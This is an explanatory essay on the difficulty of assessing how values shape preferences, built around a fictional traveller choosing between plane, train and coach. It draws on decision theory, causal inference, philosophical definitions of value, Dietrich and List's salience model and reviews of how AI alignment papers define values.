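# Why it is hard to assess how human values affect an agent's preferences

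## What it means for a value to affect a preference

People often explain what they prefer by citing what they value. A shopper may say she pays more for free-range eggs because she cares about animal welfare, or a voter may say he backs a candidate because he cares about fairness. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and decision theorists study this link, but they have no agreed way to work out how much a value changes what someone prefers, or how much it should.

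An agent is anything that chooses between options, usually a person but also an organisation or an AI system. A value is, provisionally, something an agent treats as important across many situations, such as honesty or protecting nature. Other definitions exist, and the choice between them matters. The psychologist Schwartz (2022) adds that people hold their values in an order of priority, and that most of their actions bear on more than one value.

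*Preferences* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to some agent, so "Ana prefers the train" is a different claim from "the train is better". It is comparative because it ranks one option above another, whereas calling the train good evaluates only the train.

### Ana's journey

Ana has to get to a meeting in another city. She can fly or take the train, and later a coach company opens a service on the same route. All the figures are fictitious.

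| Option | Time | Price | CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 2 hours | £60 | 150 kg |
| Train | 8 hours | £110 | 20 kg |
| Coach (added later) | 14 hours | £40 | 25 kg |

Ana says that protecting nature matters a great deal to her. She takes the plane.

Whether she *prefers* the plane depends on what the word means, and the philosopher Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, finds four meanings in ordinary English. Ana may enjoy trains more than planes, which is a comparison of enjoyment. She may judge the train better for nature and the plane better for her diary; Hausman calls these partial evaluations. She may judge the plane better once she has taken in everything she thinks relevant, which is a total evaluation. And she picks the plane on the booking screen, which is a choice ranking. (The remaining meaning, favouring, covers things like hiring rules that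 give one group a better chance, and has no bearing on Ana's ticket.)

From here on, "preference" means the total evaluation. Hausman argues that economists mostly use the word this way and ought to. Forming a preference in this sense is demanding, because Ana has to weigh conflicting considerations and can make mistakes. Her ticket is also only evidence of her preference, since she could click the wrong button.

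A preference ordering ranks all the options in a set. Economists usually require it to be complete, meaning that for every pair of options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They also usually require it to be transitive, so that if Ana prefers the plane to the train and the train to the coach, she also prefers the plane to the coach. If both conditions hold, we can usually assign each option a number, called its utility, so that a preferred option always gets a higher number. Ana's utilities for the plane, train and coach could be 3, 2 and 1, or they could be 900, 41 and −6.

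Older economists used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure, and thought people preferred whatever gave them more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should settle for rankings. In the modern sense, a higher utility for the plane means only that Ana ranks it higher, and she may still hate flying.

### Changing one thing

The impact of a value is how an agent's preference ordering would change if the agent held that value more strongly, less strongly or not at all, and everything else stayed the same.

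A deliberately crude picture of Ana's thinking makes this concrete. Suppose that an hour of travel counts for her as a cost of £15, that a kilogram of CO2 counts as a cost of *k* pounds, and that she adds both to the ticket price and ranks the options from the lowest total to the highest. Her totals are then:

- plane: 60 + 30 + 150*k* = 90 + 150*k*
- train: 110 + 120 + 20*k* = 230 + 20*k*
- coach: 40 + 210 + 25*k* = 250 + 25*k*

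The number *k* stands for how much she cares about this one aspect of protecting nature. We can assume its true value is £0.50 and then vary it.

| *k* | Plane | Train | Coach | Ranking | Pairs that change places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £90 | £230 | £250 | plane, train, coach | none |
| £0.50 (actual) | £165 | £240 | £262.50 | plane, train, coach | – |
| £1.20 | £270 | £254 | £280 | train, plane, coach | 1 of 3 |
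| £2.00 | £390 | £270 | £300 | train, coach, plane | 2 of 3 |

Ana cares enough about emissions to count the flight's as £75 against it, but her ranking would be the same if she didn't care at all. Doubling *k* from 50p to £1 doesn't change the ranking either. Raising it by another ten pence puts the train first, because the plane and the train change places at about £1.08. So a strongly held value can have no effect on how an agent ranks a particular set of options, and a small change in the value's strength can have a large effect. The effect depends on the options as much as on the agent. Ana wouldn't rank the coach above the train at any *k*, because the train has both lower emissions and a lower total for time and money.

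The table also shows why a statement of impact is incomplete unless it names a comparison. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, the statistician Holland (1986) insists that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause. Ana's concern has no impact compared with indifference, but two pairs change places when it is compared with a concern four times as strong.

"Everything else unchanged" is a harder condition to meet than it looks, partly because it includes beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes preference changes that come from new beliefs from those that come from new evaluations. For example, someone who stops believing that fluoride prevents cavities may stop preferring fluoride toothpaste while caring about their teeth as much as ever. Likewise, if Ana counted each kilogram of emissions at £1.20 but thought the flight emitted only 30 kg, she would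 put the plane's total at £126 and fly. If she then learned the true figure, she would take the train, even though her values hadn't changed.

Ana's other values are also supposed to stay fixed, which is a deeper problem. If a value's importance is always relative to other values, as Schwartz holds, then protecting nature cannot move up her order of priorities unless another value moves down. The assessor has to stipulate which one. The sums above rely on the stipulation that an hour is still worth £15.

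### Why nobody can observe it

On the morning Ana books, she has one level of concern for nature and one ranking. Nobody can observe the ranking she would have had with a different level of concern. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Let *Y*ₜ(*u*) be the response of a unit *u* under a treatment and *Y*꜀(*u*) its response under the alternative. The effect is the difference *Y*ₜ(*u*) − *Y*꜀(*u*), but it is impossible to observe both terms on the same unit. In one of Holland's examples, a fourth grader takes either a new year-long arithmetic programme or the standard one. A test at the end gives the child's score under the programme they took, but not the score they would have had under the other.

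Researchers can work around this, but every method relies on assumptions that nobody can fully test. A researcher might ask Ana for her ranking, show her a documentary that raises her concern, and ask again. This works if her ranking would have stayed the same without the film and if the first round of questions didn't affect her later answers, but people tend to remember what they said last time. Or the researcher might compare Ana with someone very similar, assuming that they are alike in every way that matters.

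The statistical approach is to study many travellers instead of Ana. Researchers randomly assign each traveller to see the documentary or not, then compare the two groups to estimate the average effect. But if the documentary would move ten travellers in a hundred from the plane to the train and annoy another ten into switching from the train to the plane, the average effect on train travel is zero even though twenty people have changed their minds. Holland warns that when we are interested in one particular unit, the average may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully anyone estimates it.

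A more radical doubt is whether a value can be a cause at all. Holland allows as causes only things that could, at least in principle, be treatments in an experiment. On this view, coaching can cause a student to do well in an exam, but being a woman cannot, because it is an attribute, and a unit whose attribute changed would no longer be the same unit. Ana's concern for nature seems to fall somewhere between coaching and an attribute. People's values shift over the years, and campaigners try to shift them, so it is easy to conceive of Ana caring somewhat more. The doubt is strongest when we suppose that she had never cared at all, because that Ana may be a different person.

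It also affects how to interpret an experiment. Imbens and Rubin tie causality to an action applied to a unit at a particular time. In the experiment above, the action is screening a documentary, so the researcher learns the effect of the documentary. Calling this the effect of the value assumes that the film changed people's rankings only by making them care more and not, for example, by teaching them how much CO2 a flight emits.

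### Four explanations of one ticket

Ana is not unusual. *Flying in the face of environmental concern* (Oates, McDonald and Thyne, 2015) starts from the observation that many otherwise green consumers still choose to fly, and reports interviews with some of them. One strategy that came up in the interviews was to leave travel habits unchanged. There are at least four possible explanations for why a person like Ana does this.

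Ana's concern about emissions may be weak, so that whatever she says, she counts a kilogram of CO2 at only five pence. Or her concern may be real but outweighed by other things, as in the sums above, where she counts a kilogram at fifty pence and still prefers the plane. She buys the same ticket in both cases, but a better train would show which explanation is right. Suppose one took 4 hours and cost £70, with the same 20 kg of CO2. At five pence a kilogram, the plane totals £97.50 and this train £131, so she flies. At fifty pence, the totals are £165 and £140, so she takes the train.

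Ana may instead have booked as usual, looking at times and prices, without thinking about the emissions. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2012) builds a formal theory on this possibility, in which an agent's preferences depend on the "motivationally salient" properties of the options, meaning those the agent takes into account when forming the preference. One car buyer considers whether a car is cheap, safe and environmentally friendly, while another considers whether it will impress the neighbours. Knowing a fact may not be enough for it to affect a preference. *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) describes a policy maker who understands in the abstract that a foreign policy leads to war, but is unmoved because he or she has no grasp of what war involves. Ana could likewise read "150 kg" without grasping what it means. Her own report would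 not settle whether her values affected her choice, though, since Schwartz maintains that the impact of values on everyday decisions is rarely conscious.

Finally, Ana may not connect flying with protecting nature. She may take the phrase to mean looking after hedgerows and birds and picking up litter. Or she may reason that the plane will leave with or without her, so her being on it does no extra harm.

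These explanations lead to different predictions about what would change her ranking. If her concern is weak or outweighed, enough extra concern will make her rank the train first. If she never thinks of the emissions, or thinks them irrelevant, she could care ten times as much about nature and still fly, because she leaves the 150 kg out of her comparison. A line about emissions on the booking page might then change her ranking. Several of the explanations may also hold at once, which is one reason a single choice is weak evidence.

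### What values do and what they should do

So far the question has been descriptive: how does Ana's concern for nature affect her preferences? A separate, normative question is how it should affect them. Dietrich and List distinguish motivating reasons, which may affect the preferences an agent actually has, from normative reasons, which may affect the preferences the agent ought to have. Their example is a man who prefers to drive recklessly. The danger to other people is a normative reason for him to give up that preference, even if it does not motivate him.

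Whether a value changes a preference is a separate question from whether the preference follows from the person's priorities. If Ana counts a kilogram at fifty pence, her concern doesn't change her ranking, but her priorities still imply that she should fly. A critic who says she is wrong needs a standard for how much a kilogram ought to count.

Philosophers disagree about whether such a standard exists. Followers of David Hume hold that a preference is open to rational criticism only if it is inconsistent with the agent's other preferences or rests on a false belief. They could correct Ana if she thought that the flight emits 30 kg, but they would have no rational grounds to criticise her if she knew the facts and valued a kilogram at five pence. Other philosophers look for a standard in second-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. An addict may prefer not to prefer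 smoking, and Ana may wish that she wanted to take the train. Ana's preference could then be criticised by her own standards. Criticism by values she does not share, such as those of an employer writing a travel policy or a government taxing flights, needs a separate defence.

### The steps of an assessment

1. Define the value. "Protecting nature" can cover the climate, the local birds or both, and Ana's flight counts against only some versions.
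2. Model its effect. Adding up pounds assumes that time, money and emissions share a scale, and they may not.
3. Measure how strongly the agent holds it. Saying that nature matters a great deal costs Ana nothing.
4. Measure what the agent prefers. What people say they prefer and what they buy can disagree.
5. Estimate the link. Nobody can observe the same person at the same moment with and without the value.
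6. Infer values from choices, where choices are all there is. Many different sets of values would have led to the same plane ticket.
7. Decide which values should count, and whose. People disagree, and measurement alone cannot settle it.
8. Test an artificial agent. A system can make the right choices under test for reasons unrelated to the value.

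## Deciding what counts as a value

So far we have provisionally defined a value as something an agent treats as important across many situations. Psychologists, philosophers and economists have more careful definitions, but they disagree about what kind of thing a value is. It could be a goal, a desire, a judgement, a preference, or something in the world that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. The definition we choose determines what would count as evidence that Ana values nature.

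### Goals that guide choices

Most psychologists who study values treat them as broad goals. Milton Rokeach, whose surveys shaped the field in the 1960s and 1970s, defined a value as an enduring belief that one way of behaving, or one end state of life, is preferable to its opposite. Schwartz builds on this definition, describing values as beliefs tied to emotion that refer to desirable goals and that people use as standards. Values are more general than attitudes and norms, which usually concern specific actions, objects or situations. For example, disliking budget airlines is an attitude, and "we don't fly to meetings under an hour long" might be a norm in Ana's office.

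On this definition, one plane ticket is weak evidence of Ana's values, since a broad goal should influence her in many situations. A researcher would instead ask her, usually with a questionnaire, how important protecting nature is compared with her other goals. Her emotions would also be evidence. The European Social Survey (2023) describes people who value independence as agitated when something threatens it and despairing when they cannot protect it. So if Ana values nature, she should be upset when a developer drains the local marsh, even if she has no choice to make.

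### Desires one wants to have

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt was interested in people at odds with their own desires. In 1971 he proposed that what matters is a person's second-order volitions, meaning desires about which of their desires should move them to act. Wanting to have a desire isn't enough. Course notes from Pomona College give Frankfurt's example of a doctor who wants to feel an addict's cravings to understand his patients, but has no wish to take the drug. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) describes Frankfurt's view as also requiring that the person be satisfied with the second-order desire, meaning that they have no higher-order aversion to it.

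Frankfurt was explaining what makes a desire a person's own, and other philosophers have used the same structure to explain valuing. In *Dispositional theories of value*, an essay from 1989, Lewis (2009) argues that to value something is to desire to desire it. He distinguishes what people value now from what is a value, which is whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, when we imagine it as fully and vividly as possible. Ana may not want to care more about emissions today, but she might want to if she could really picture what they do.

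The evidence here is Ana's attitude to her own motives. An assessor would want to know whether she wishes emissions had more influence on her choices, and whether she acts on that wish, for example by asking a friend to nag her.

### Judgements about what is good

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why second-order desires should have any special authority, since they are still desires. If two of Ana's desires conflict, a desire about them just adds another contender, and she may not care which of her second-order desires wins. Frankfurt had replied that a person can commit decisively to one desire, after which no further question arises. Watson calls this arbitrary. The condition about having no higher aversion stops the regress, but a person can lack an aversion simply because she has never thought about the matter. Watson also thinks that people usually start by asking which course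 of action is most worth pursuing, rather than which of their desires should win.

Watson himself holds that to value something is to judge it good, which is different from wanting it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, even though he sees nothing good in doing so, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh. Watson suggests that an agent's values are the principles and ends she would set out, when calm and not deceiving herself, as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. T. M. Scanlon similarly holds that to value something is to believe one has reasons for certain positive attitudes and actions towards it.

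To find out what Ana values in this sense, an assessor would have to ask her to reflect on more than one day, because a strong desire can temporarily influence what a person judges to be good. The assessor could also check her behaviour, since Watson would say she didn't have her supposed concern if she were never inclined to act on it, even in appropriate circumstances. But he admits that valuing is hard to distinguish from wanting in behavioural terms, since part of valuing something is wanting it.

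Emotions are also less reliable evidence of values on Watson's account than on Schwartz's. Someone brought up to think that divorce is wicked may feel guilty about leaving a marriage that she sees no reason to continue. Her guilt reflects her upbringing and doesn't show that she values staying married.

### Things that merit a response

When Ana says that nature is valuable, she seems to be talking about nature, not herself. On fitting-attitude theories, her claim is about which responses nature merits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* gives a simpler example: a person is admirable if they merit admiration, whether or not anyone admires them. Likewise, nature is valuable if it merits protection, respect, enjoyment or some other favourable response. These theories fall between G. E. Moore's view that goodness is basic and nothing can explain it,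 and views like Lewis's, which explain it by how people would in fact respond.

Scanlon defends a "buck-passing" version, in which calling something valuable means saying that it has other properties that give people reasons to respond to it in certain ways. Its being valuable isn't an additional reason. So anyone who scores options should avoid counting the same reason twice. If Ana has already charged the flight £75 for its 150 kg of CO2, she shouldn't charge it again for "being bad for nature", because the harm the CO2 does is what makes the flight bad for nature.

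Critics object that the explanation is backwards, and that it is fitting to protect nature because nature is valuable. Whichever side is right, studying Ana cannot establish whether nature merits protection. The evidence for that would be arguments about ecosystems, animals, future people and the reasons they give us. Psychology could only show how far Ana recognises those reasons.

### Preferences themselves

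The simplest definition identifies values with preferences. Watson quotes a similar, earlier view from the philosopher R. B. Perry, who held that any object of interest has value, where "interest" covers all liking, wanting and seeking. Economists often use a similar definition, as do many AI researchers. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, defines values as "systematic preferences", criteria by which people judge some options better than others. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, says readers may read "value" as "desire" or "preference", and represents each value as an outcome paired with a number.

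This definition is attractive because choices are easier to observe than reflective judgements or desires about desires. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, grants that economists have done well by treating preferences as black boxes, but argues that this makes preferences a poor definition of value. In one of his examples, children can point at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing that they will receive the treats from the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five, so a model built only on their choices would imply that they like having fewer treats.

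A black box also gives no guidance when circumstances change. American law once held that a landowner controlled the space above his land indefinitely far up. After aircraft were invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change was acceptable because landowners lost little of what they had wanted from owning land. Nobody could work that out without knowing the reasons behind the preference for unlimited height.

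### Two travellers with one ticket

Whether Ana values nature depends on the definition of a value and on facts about her that we can't learn from her ticket. We can imagine two versions of her who both take the £60 plane.

Forgetful Ana books travel by time and price, without thinking about emissions. She ranks protecting nature second among ten broad goals. Given time to reflect, she would defend it as part of a decent life, and when a colleague mentions emissions, she feels inclined to look up trains. She has never considered which desires she would like to have.

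Guilty Ana counts each kilogram of CO2 as a cost of fifty pence, but only because her strict parents taught her to feel bad about waste. When she thinks about it calmly, she sees nothing wrong with flying and doesn't believe nature matters much. She ranks protecting nature ninth out of ten, and she would love to be rid of the guilt.

Suppose the airline offers both of them a seat on cleaner fuel, which costs £10 more and emits 30 kg less. Forgetful Ana compares £90 with £100 and keeps the ordinary seat. Guilty Ana compares £165 with £160 and pays the extra £10.

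| A value is… | Evidence | Does forgetful Ana value nature? | Does guilty Ana? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a guiding goal | its rank among her goals | yes | hardly |
| a desire she wants to have | whether she wants the concern to move her | no | no |
| a judgement about what is good | what she would defend when calm | yes | no |
| something that merits a response | arguments about nature | nature may be valuable either way | nature may be valuable either way |
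| a preference | what she gives up for lower emissions | no | yes |

Guilty Ana's purchases suggest that she is the one who values nature, but her considered views suggest the opposite. Watson distinguishes guilt from valuing by looking at the reasons each gives a person to act. A strong desire can give someone a reason to act because leaving it unsatisfied is unpleasant, but this is only a reason to get rid of the desire, and a tranquilliser might work just as well. Guilty Ana would be happy with a pill that removed her guilt, whereas someone who thought nature worth protecting would think the same pill made them worse at noticing something important.

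People who agree on a definition can still disagree about a case. De Font-Reaulx defines a valuation as how the agent *would* judge an outcome if she encountered it, so a person can value things she has never thought about. If forgetful Ana would favour the cleaner seat once someone mentioned the fuel, he could say she valued lower emissions all along, while an economist who relied on her actual bookings would say she didn't.

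### When the question becomes trivial

Suppose an economist defines Ana's values as her preference ordering, which is what her values are supposed to affect. If she came to value the train above the plane, she would by definition also come to prefer it. Every value would have a complete impact on every agent's preferences, and no observation could show otherwise. Saying that Ana prefers the plane because she values it more would explain nothing, since it would only restate her preference.

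De Font-Reaulx points out that a utility function leaves out why an agent wants something. In his example, Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid the flu. A utility function can assign high numbers to being vaccinated and to being free of flu, but it cannot represent that she wants the first because she wants the second. Any claim about the impact of a value requires this kind of explanatory link.

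Someone who equates values with preferences can keep the question from being trivial by separating general preferences from particular ones, because a general preference can affect a particular one. Heylighen's systematic preferences are general, such as the preference for buying the more sustainable product, other things being equal. Ana's *k*, the cost in pounds that she attaches to a kilogram of CO2, is also general, while her ranking of the plane above the train is particular.

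The explanation becomes circular again, though, if the only evidence for the general preference is the choice it is meant to explain. Ana's plane ticket shows that *k* is below about £1.08, since above that she would have taken the train. Explaining her ticket by saying that *k* is below £1.08 just repeats the fact that she bought it. The cleaner seat gives separate evidence, because if she pays £10 to avoid 30 kg, *k* must be above about 33p. She should then also prefer the better train, which takes 4 hours, costs £70 and emits 20 kg, to the ordinary flight, since that only requires *k* to be above about 31p. If she were offered only those two and still preferred to fly, the model would be wrong.

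On most of the other definitions, the value and the preference are different states of the agent, and either can exist without the other. The assessor therefore has to measure both, and must measure the value without using the preferences it is supposed to explain. On fitting-attitude theories, if nature's value is a fact about nature, Ana cannot have more or less of it, so the assessor has to measure how far she recognises the reasons it gives her.

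### One value or many, thin or thick

All values might also derive from one. Monists hold that a single value, such as happiness, explains why everything else is worth having. Pluralists hold that several things are good in themselves, perhaps including knowledge, love and justice.

A monist about happiness thinks protecting nature matters only because clean air and living rivers make people, and maybe animals, happier. On this view, Ana would have to estimate the effect of 130 kg of CO2 on happiness to work out how much protecting nature should affect her ranking. A pluralist can hold that the harm to nature counts even if nobody is less happy, but then has to say how it compares with a day of Ana's time. Adding up costs in pounds doesn't by itself make someone a monist, because a pluralist can accept that Ana trades different goods against each other at some rate. But the pluralist has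 to explain what determines that rate, and some pluralists doubt that such a rate always exists.

Researchers also have to choose how much description to build into a value. "Good" is a thin concept, because calling an act good evaluates it but barely describes it. "Cruel" is a thick concept, because it condemns an act and also tells us that someone inflicted suffering or was indifferent to it. Philosophers disagree about whether the description and the condemnation can be separated. Anthropologists use "thick" and "thin" for a related contrast, in which a thick description of a practice includes the social setting that gives it its meaning.

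When values are stated in thin terms such as "good", agreement looks easier than it is. Almost everyone will say they want to do what is good for the planet. Asking whether a flight is *wasteful* is more informative, because people can dispute it by pointing to facts, such as whether the meeting could have been a phone call. But the meaning of a thick term like "wasteful" depends partly on the outlook of the people who use it, so people in different countries may understand a survey question about waste slightly differently.

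### What AI researchers mean by the word

Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined whether these researchers say what values are. The team began with four influential papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, sorted these by citation count, and kept 94 that dealt centrally with aligning AI to values. Two team members read each paper and answered a list of questions about it.

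Of the papers reviewed, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Even so, 90% treated values as measurable and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, while only 9% based values on principles. Typically, researchers showed human raters or another language model two responses to the same prompt and recorded which one they favoured.

The sample is biased towards this result. All four starting papers, including *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, are about training systems on human preferences or feedback, so papers that cite them are likely to use preferences as well. The 82% is good evidence about this large and influential branch of alignment research, but a different set of starting papers might have given a lower figure.

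The annotators also had trouble agreeing on some of the questions. Smart and colleagues report both raw agreement, which is how often two annotators gave the same answer, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce.

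| Question about each paper | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Are values measurable? | 88.8% | 0.541 |
| Preferences or principles? | 85.5% | 0.467 |
| Does it define value? | 75.1% | 0.221 |
| Monism or pluralism? | 54.0% | 0.218 |
| Thin or thick? | 52.8% | 0.239 |

When one answer is very common, kappa can be low even though the annotators usually agree. Here they agreed 75% of the time, but kappa was only 0.221. As a rough calculation, two people who each answered "no, it doesn't define value" for a random 79% of papers would agree by chance about 67% of the time (0.79² + 0.21²), and 75% is only modestly higher.

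The low kappa doesn't refute the finding that most papers leave values undefined. If the 79% is the share of all individual answers, and annotators disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, then both annotators found no definition in roughly two-thirds of them. The true share could be anywhere from about 67% to 91%, or outside that range if both annotators sometimes made the same mistake. The annotations therefore support saying "most", but not a figure as precise as 79%. The low kappa is also a reason not to rely on the verdict for any single paper.

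The figures for monism and for thick concepts are much less reliable. Smart and colleagues report that 66% of papers gave thin descriptions of values and 3% gave thick ones, but two annotators gave the same answer only about half the time. They also report overall agreement of around 85%, but the fifteen agreement rates they list average 70%. Perhaps the higher figure is for agreement after the annotators had discussed their differences.

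Some of the disagreement probably comes from the questions, which Smart and colleagues acknowledge were hard to reduce to two or three possible answers. They call Schwartz's theory "ultimately monistic" because people resolve conflicts between values using a hierarchy of importance. But they define monism as the view that a single value explains the value of everything, and Schwartz's theory still has ten values, even though they are ranked. If experts can classify the same theory in opposite ways, we can't tell from low agreement whether the papers or the categories were vague.

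McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed a different sample, computer science papers published up to November 2023. They analysed the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of 172 papers and studied 85 of those in full. They too found that researchers used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably, even though they had mostly selected papers that tried to define value alignment, which should have been more careful about terms than most. Only one person did the coding, so we can't tell whether a second reader would have seen the same pattern.

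McKinlay and colleagues propose separating values, goals and preferences. Values are the most general and abstract. People draw on them to form goals in particular contexts, and their preferences between options reflect both, along with whatever has priority at the time. Ana might value protecting nature, aim to halve her travel emissions this year, and prefer the train for this trip. The separation shows two places where a value can lose its influence. Ana might never turn her concern into a goal about travel, or she might have the goal and let a deadline override it. It also means that a goal is uncertain evidence of a value, since someone else might want to halve their travel emissions to impress an employer.

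### Whether a working definition is enough

A researcher might reply that measurement can start before any of this is settled. Instrument makers built useful thermometers long before physicists understood heat, and better measurements helped physicists work out what it was. Similarly, agreement in psychology on the most useful way to conceptualise values has emerged gradually since the 1950s, according to the European Social Survey, and researchers have collected a great deal of data in the meantime.

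The comparison with thermometers is only partly fair. Early thermometers contained different liquids and didn't agree exactly, but they nearly always agreed on which of two baths was hotter, which gave people good reason to think they were all measuring roughly the same thing. Measures of value may not agree even on order, since one measure puts forgetful Ana ahead of guilty Ana and another reverses the order.

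Such a disagreement can change a study's result. In a hypothetical group of 100 travellers, 80 fly. One researcher counts people as valuing nature if they rank it among their top three goals. Another counts those who paid extra for a less polluting seat on an earlier trip.

| Who counts as valuing nature | Of those, how many fly | Of the rest, how many fly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 who rank it in their top three | 56 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | none |
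| 30 who paid for a cleaner seat | 15 (50%) | 65 of 70 (93%) | 43 points |

The first researcher reports that valuing nature makes no difference to how people travel, and the second reports that it makes an enormous difference. Both did the arithmetic correctly. But the second result follows partly from how that researcher defined valuing nature, which includes paying for a cleaner seat. Paying for a cleaner seat is already a preference about travel and emissions, so we should expect it to predict other preferences of that kind.

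A working definition is therefore good enough for a claim stated in its terms. "People who rank nature highly fly as often as everyone else" is true of these travellers whatever values turn out to be. The claim becomes misleading when someone shortens it to "caring about nature has no effect on flying", or compares it with a study that used the other definition.

For some tasks, the definitions also agree well enough that nobody has to choose between them. Smart and colleagues disapprovingly quote the phrase "No need to solve human values" from a 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues, who assume that they can align an AI system well enough to avoid catastrophic outcomes without first answering the philosophical questions. The assumption is reasonable for that limited aim, because avoiding a catastrophe that kills millions of people is a widely shared goal, a desire that people are glad to have,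 a judgement they would defend when calm, and a preference. An AI travel assistant booking a ticket for forgetful Ana would have a harder task. If it relied on her past bookings, it would choose the plane without asking her, but if it relied on her ranking of goals, it would at least have to ask her about the train.

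## Modelling how values produce a preference ordering

After deciding what counts as a value, an assessor needs a model of how values produce a ranking. One such model is the sums in pounds, which used one rate for an hour of Ana's time and another for a kilogram of CO2. This model assumes that she always notices both and that both have a price. Other models drop one or the other of these assumptions, and the same change in someone's ranking can mean different things under different models.

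### Properties, salience and weighing

Standard rational choice theory describes what an agent should do given her preferences, but takes those preferences as fixed. Dietrich and List try to explain where preferences come from. In their model, an agent ranks a set of options, such as four cakes. Each option has or lacks various properties, such as being sweet. The agent's *motivational state*, M, is the set of properties that are salient to her when she forms her preference. She also has a *weighing relation*, which ranks combinations of properties. It might rank being healthy above being sweet, and both together above either alone.

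To compare two options, list the properties in M that each one has, ignore everything else about them, and check which list comes higher in the weighing relation. Write x ≿ᴹ y for "in state M, the agent likes x at least as much as y", and ≥ for the weighing relation. Her preferences are *property-based* if there is a single relation ≥ such that, for every possible state M and every pair of options x and y:

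x ≿ᴹ y if and only if {P in M : x has P} ≥ {P in M : y has P}

M can change from one occasion to the next, but the same weighing relation has to work for all of them.

In the cake example, only two properties can become salient, sweet and healthy, and the weighing relation is {sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {sweet} > { }. The empty brackets stand for having neither property. This one relation produces four different orderings (the sign ~ marks a tie):

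| Salient properties | Ordering of the four cakes |
|---|---|
| sweet and healthy | sweet healthy > plain healthy > sweet unhealthy > plain unhealthy |
| sweet only | sweet healthy ~ sweet unhealthy > plain healthy ~ plain unhealthy |
| healthy only | sweet healthy ~ plain healthy > sweet unhealthy ~ plain unhealthy |
| neither | all four tie |

A person's preferences can change while her values stay the same. For example, someone who considers both sweetness and health prefers the plain healthy cake to the sweet unhealthy one. If she stops thinking about health, she prefers the sweet one. Her weighing relation is the same as before, but an observer might wrongly conclude that she now cares less about her health.

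The same thing can happen to forgetful Ana. Suppose the plane is quick and cheap, the train is low-emission, and her weighing relation puts {low-emission} above {quick, cheap}. While she thinks only about speed and price, the plane's list is {quick, cheap} and the train's list is empty, so she prefers to fly. If a line on the booking page reminds her of emissions, the train's list becomes {low-emission} and she prefers the train. Experiments would be needed to show whether such lines work.

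Salience is less clearly separate from value in another of Dietrich and List's examples, in which someone who has had gallstones starts choosing food by whether it is healthy and loses interest in whether it tastes rich. In the model, only this person's motivational state has changed, but losing interest in rich food sounds a lot like ceasing to value it. Forgetful Ana would still defend protecting nature if someone asked her, so it makes sense to say she has the value and overlooks it. The patient might have no such attachment to rich food. The model treats the two cases alike, so the assessor needs a definition of value to tell them apart.

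### When a weighing relation exists

Dietrich and List prove that an agent has a weighing relation if her preferences meet two conditions:

1. She is indifferent between any two options that have the same salient properties.
2. If more properties become salient, but neither of two options has any of them, her preference between those two options stays the same.

The proof also assumes that if two motivational states are possible for the agent, so is the state containing only the properties they share. Conversely, any agent with a weighing relation meets both conditions. An assessor can therefore look for violations of the conditions without knowing how the agent weighs anything.

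Dietrich and List consider an apparent violation of the second condition. A man prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant. Then he starts wondering whether dinner comes with Bordeaux, which puts him in a more refined mood, and he comes to prefer the vegan restaurant. Neither place serves wine, so the condition seems to fail. They answer that another property, such as whether the food is sophisticated, must have become salient along with the wine, and that the vegan restaurant has it. This is plausible, but a defender of the model could explain away any apparent violation by inventing a newly salient property.

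The conditions allow a property's weight to depend on which other properties accompany it. Being slow may matter little on a train with a desk but a great deal on a cramped coach. Dietrich and List want to allow for this, so they reject a stronger version of the second condition that would make each property's contribution independent of the others.

Nor do the conditions guarantee that an agent has an order of priority among single properties. Suppose the only cars for sale are a Hummer, which is fast and big, a Beetle, which is fast and green, and a hybrid, which is big and green. A buyer might be indifferent between the three when she has all the properties in mind, but rank them differently when she thinks of only two:

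| Salient properties | Her ordering | What this implies |
|---|---|---|
| fast, big | Hummer > Beetle > hybrid | fast outranks big |
| big, green | hybrid > Hummer > Beetle | big outranks green |
| fast, green | Beetle > hybrid > Hummer | green outranks fast |

Each ordering is transitive, but the last column forms a cycle. This is possible because every car has two of the properties. If there were also three cars that were only fast, only big and only green, she would have to put those three in some order when she had all three properties in mind. If researchers ask this buyer to rank speed, size and greenness in a questionnaire, she will give an answer, but her ranking may not correspond to anything in how she forms her preferences.

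### Could anything refute the model?

One objection is that the model has too many adjustable parts. The modeller chooses the properties, decides which are salient and picks the weighing relation. If Ana flies on Monday and takes the train on Tuesday, the modeller can always explain the change by supposing that different properties were salient to her.

Dietrich and List reply that the model makes definite predictions once researchers add three hypotheses. The first is about which motivational states are possible. For example, attention to money might crowd out attention to charity, as Richard Titmuss suggested when he compared paid blood donation in the US with unpaid donation in the UK. The second is about which observable situations trigger which states, and the third specifies the weighing relation. If the predictions fail, researchers have to decide whether to give up the model or one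 of the added hypotheses, but Dietrich and List point out that this happens throughout science.

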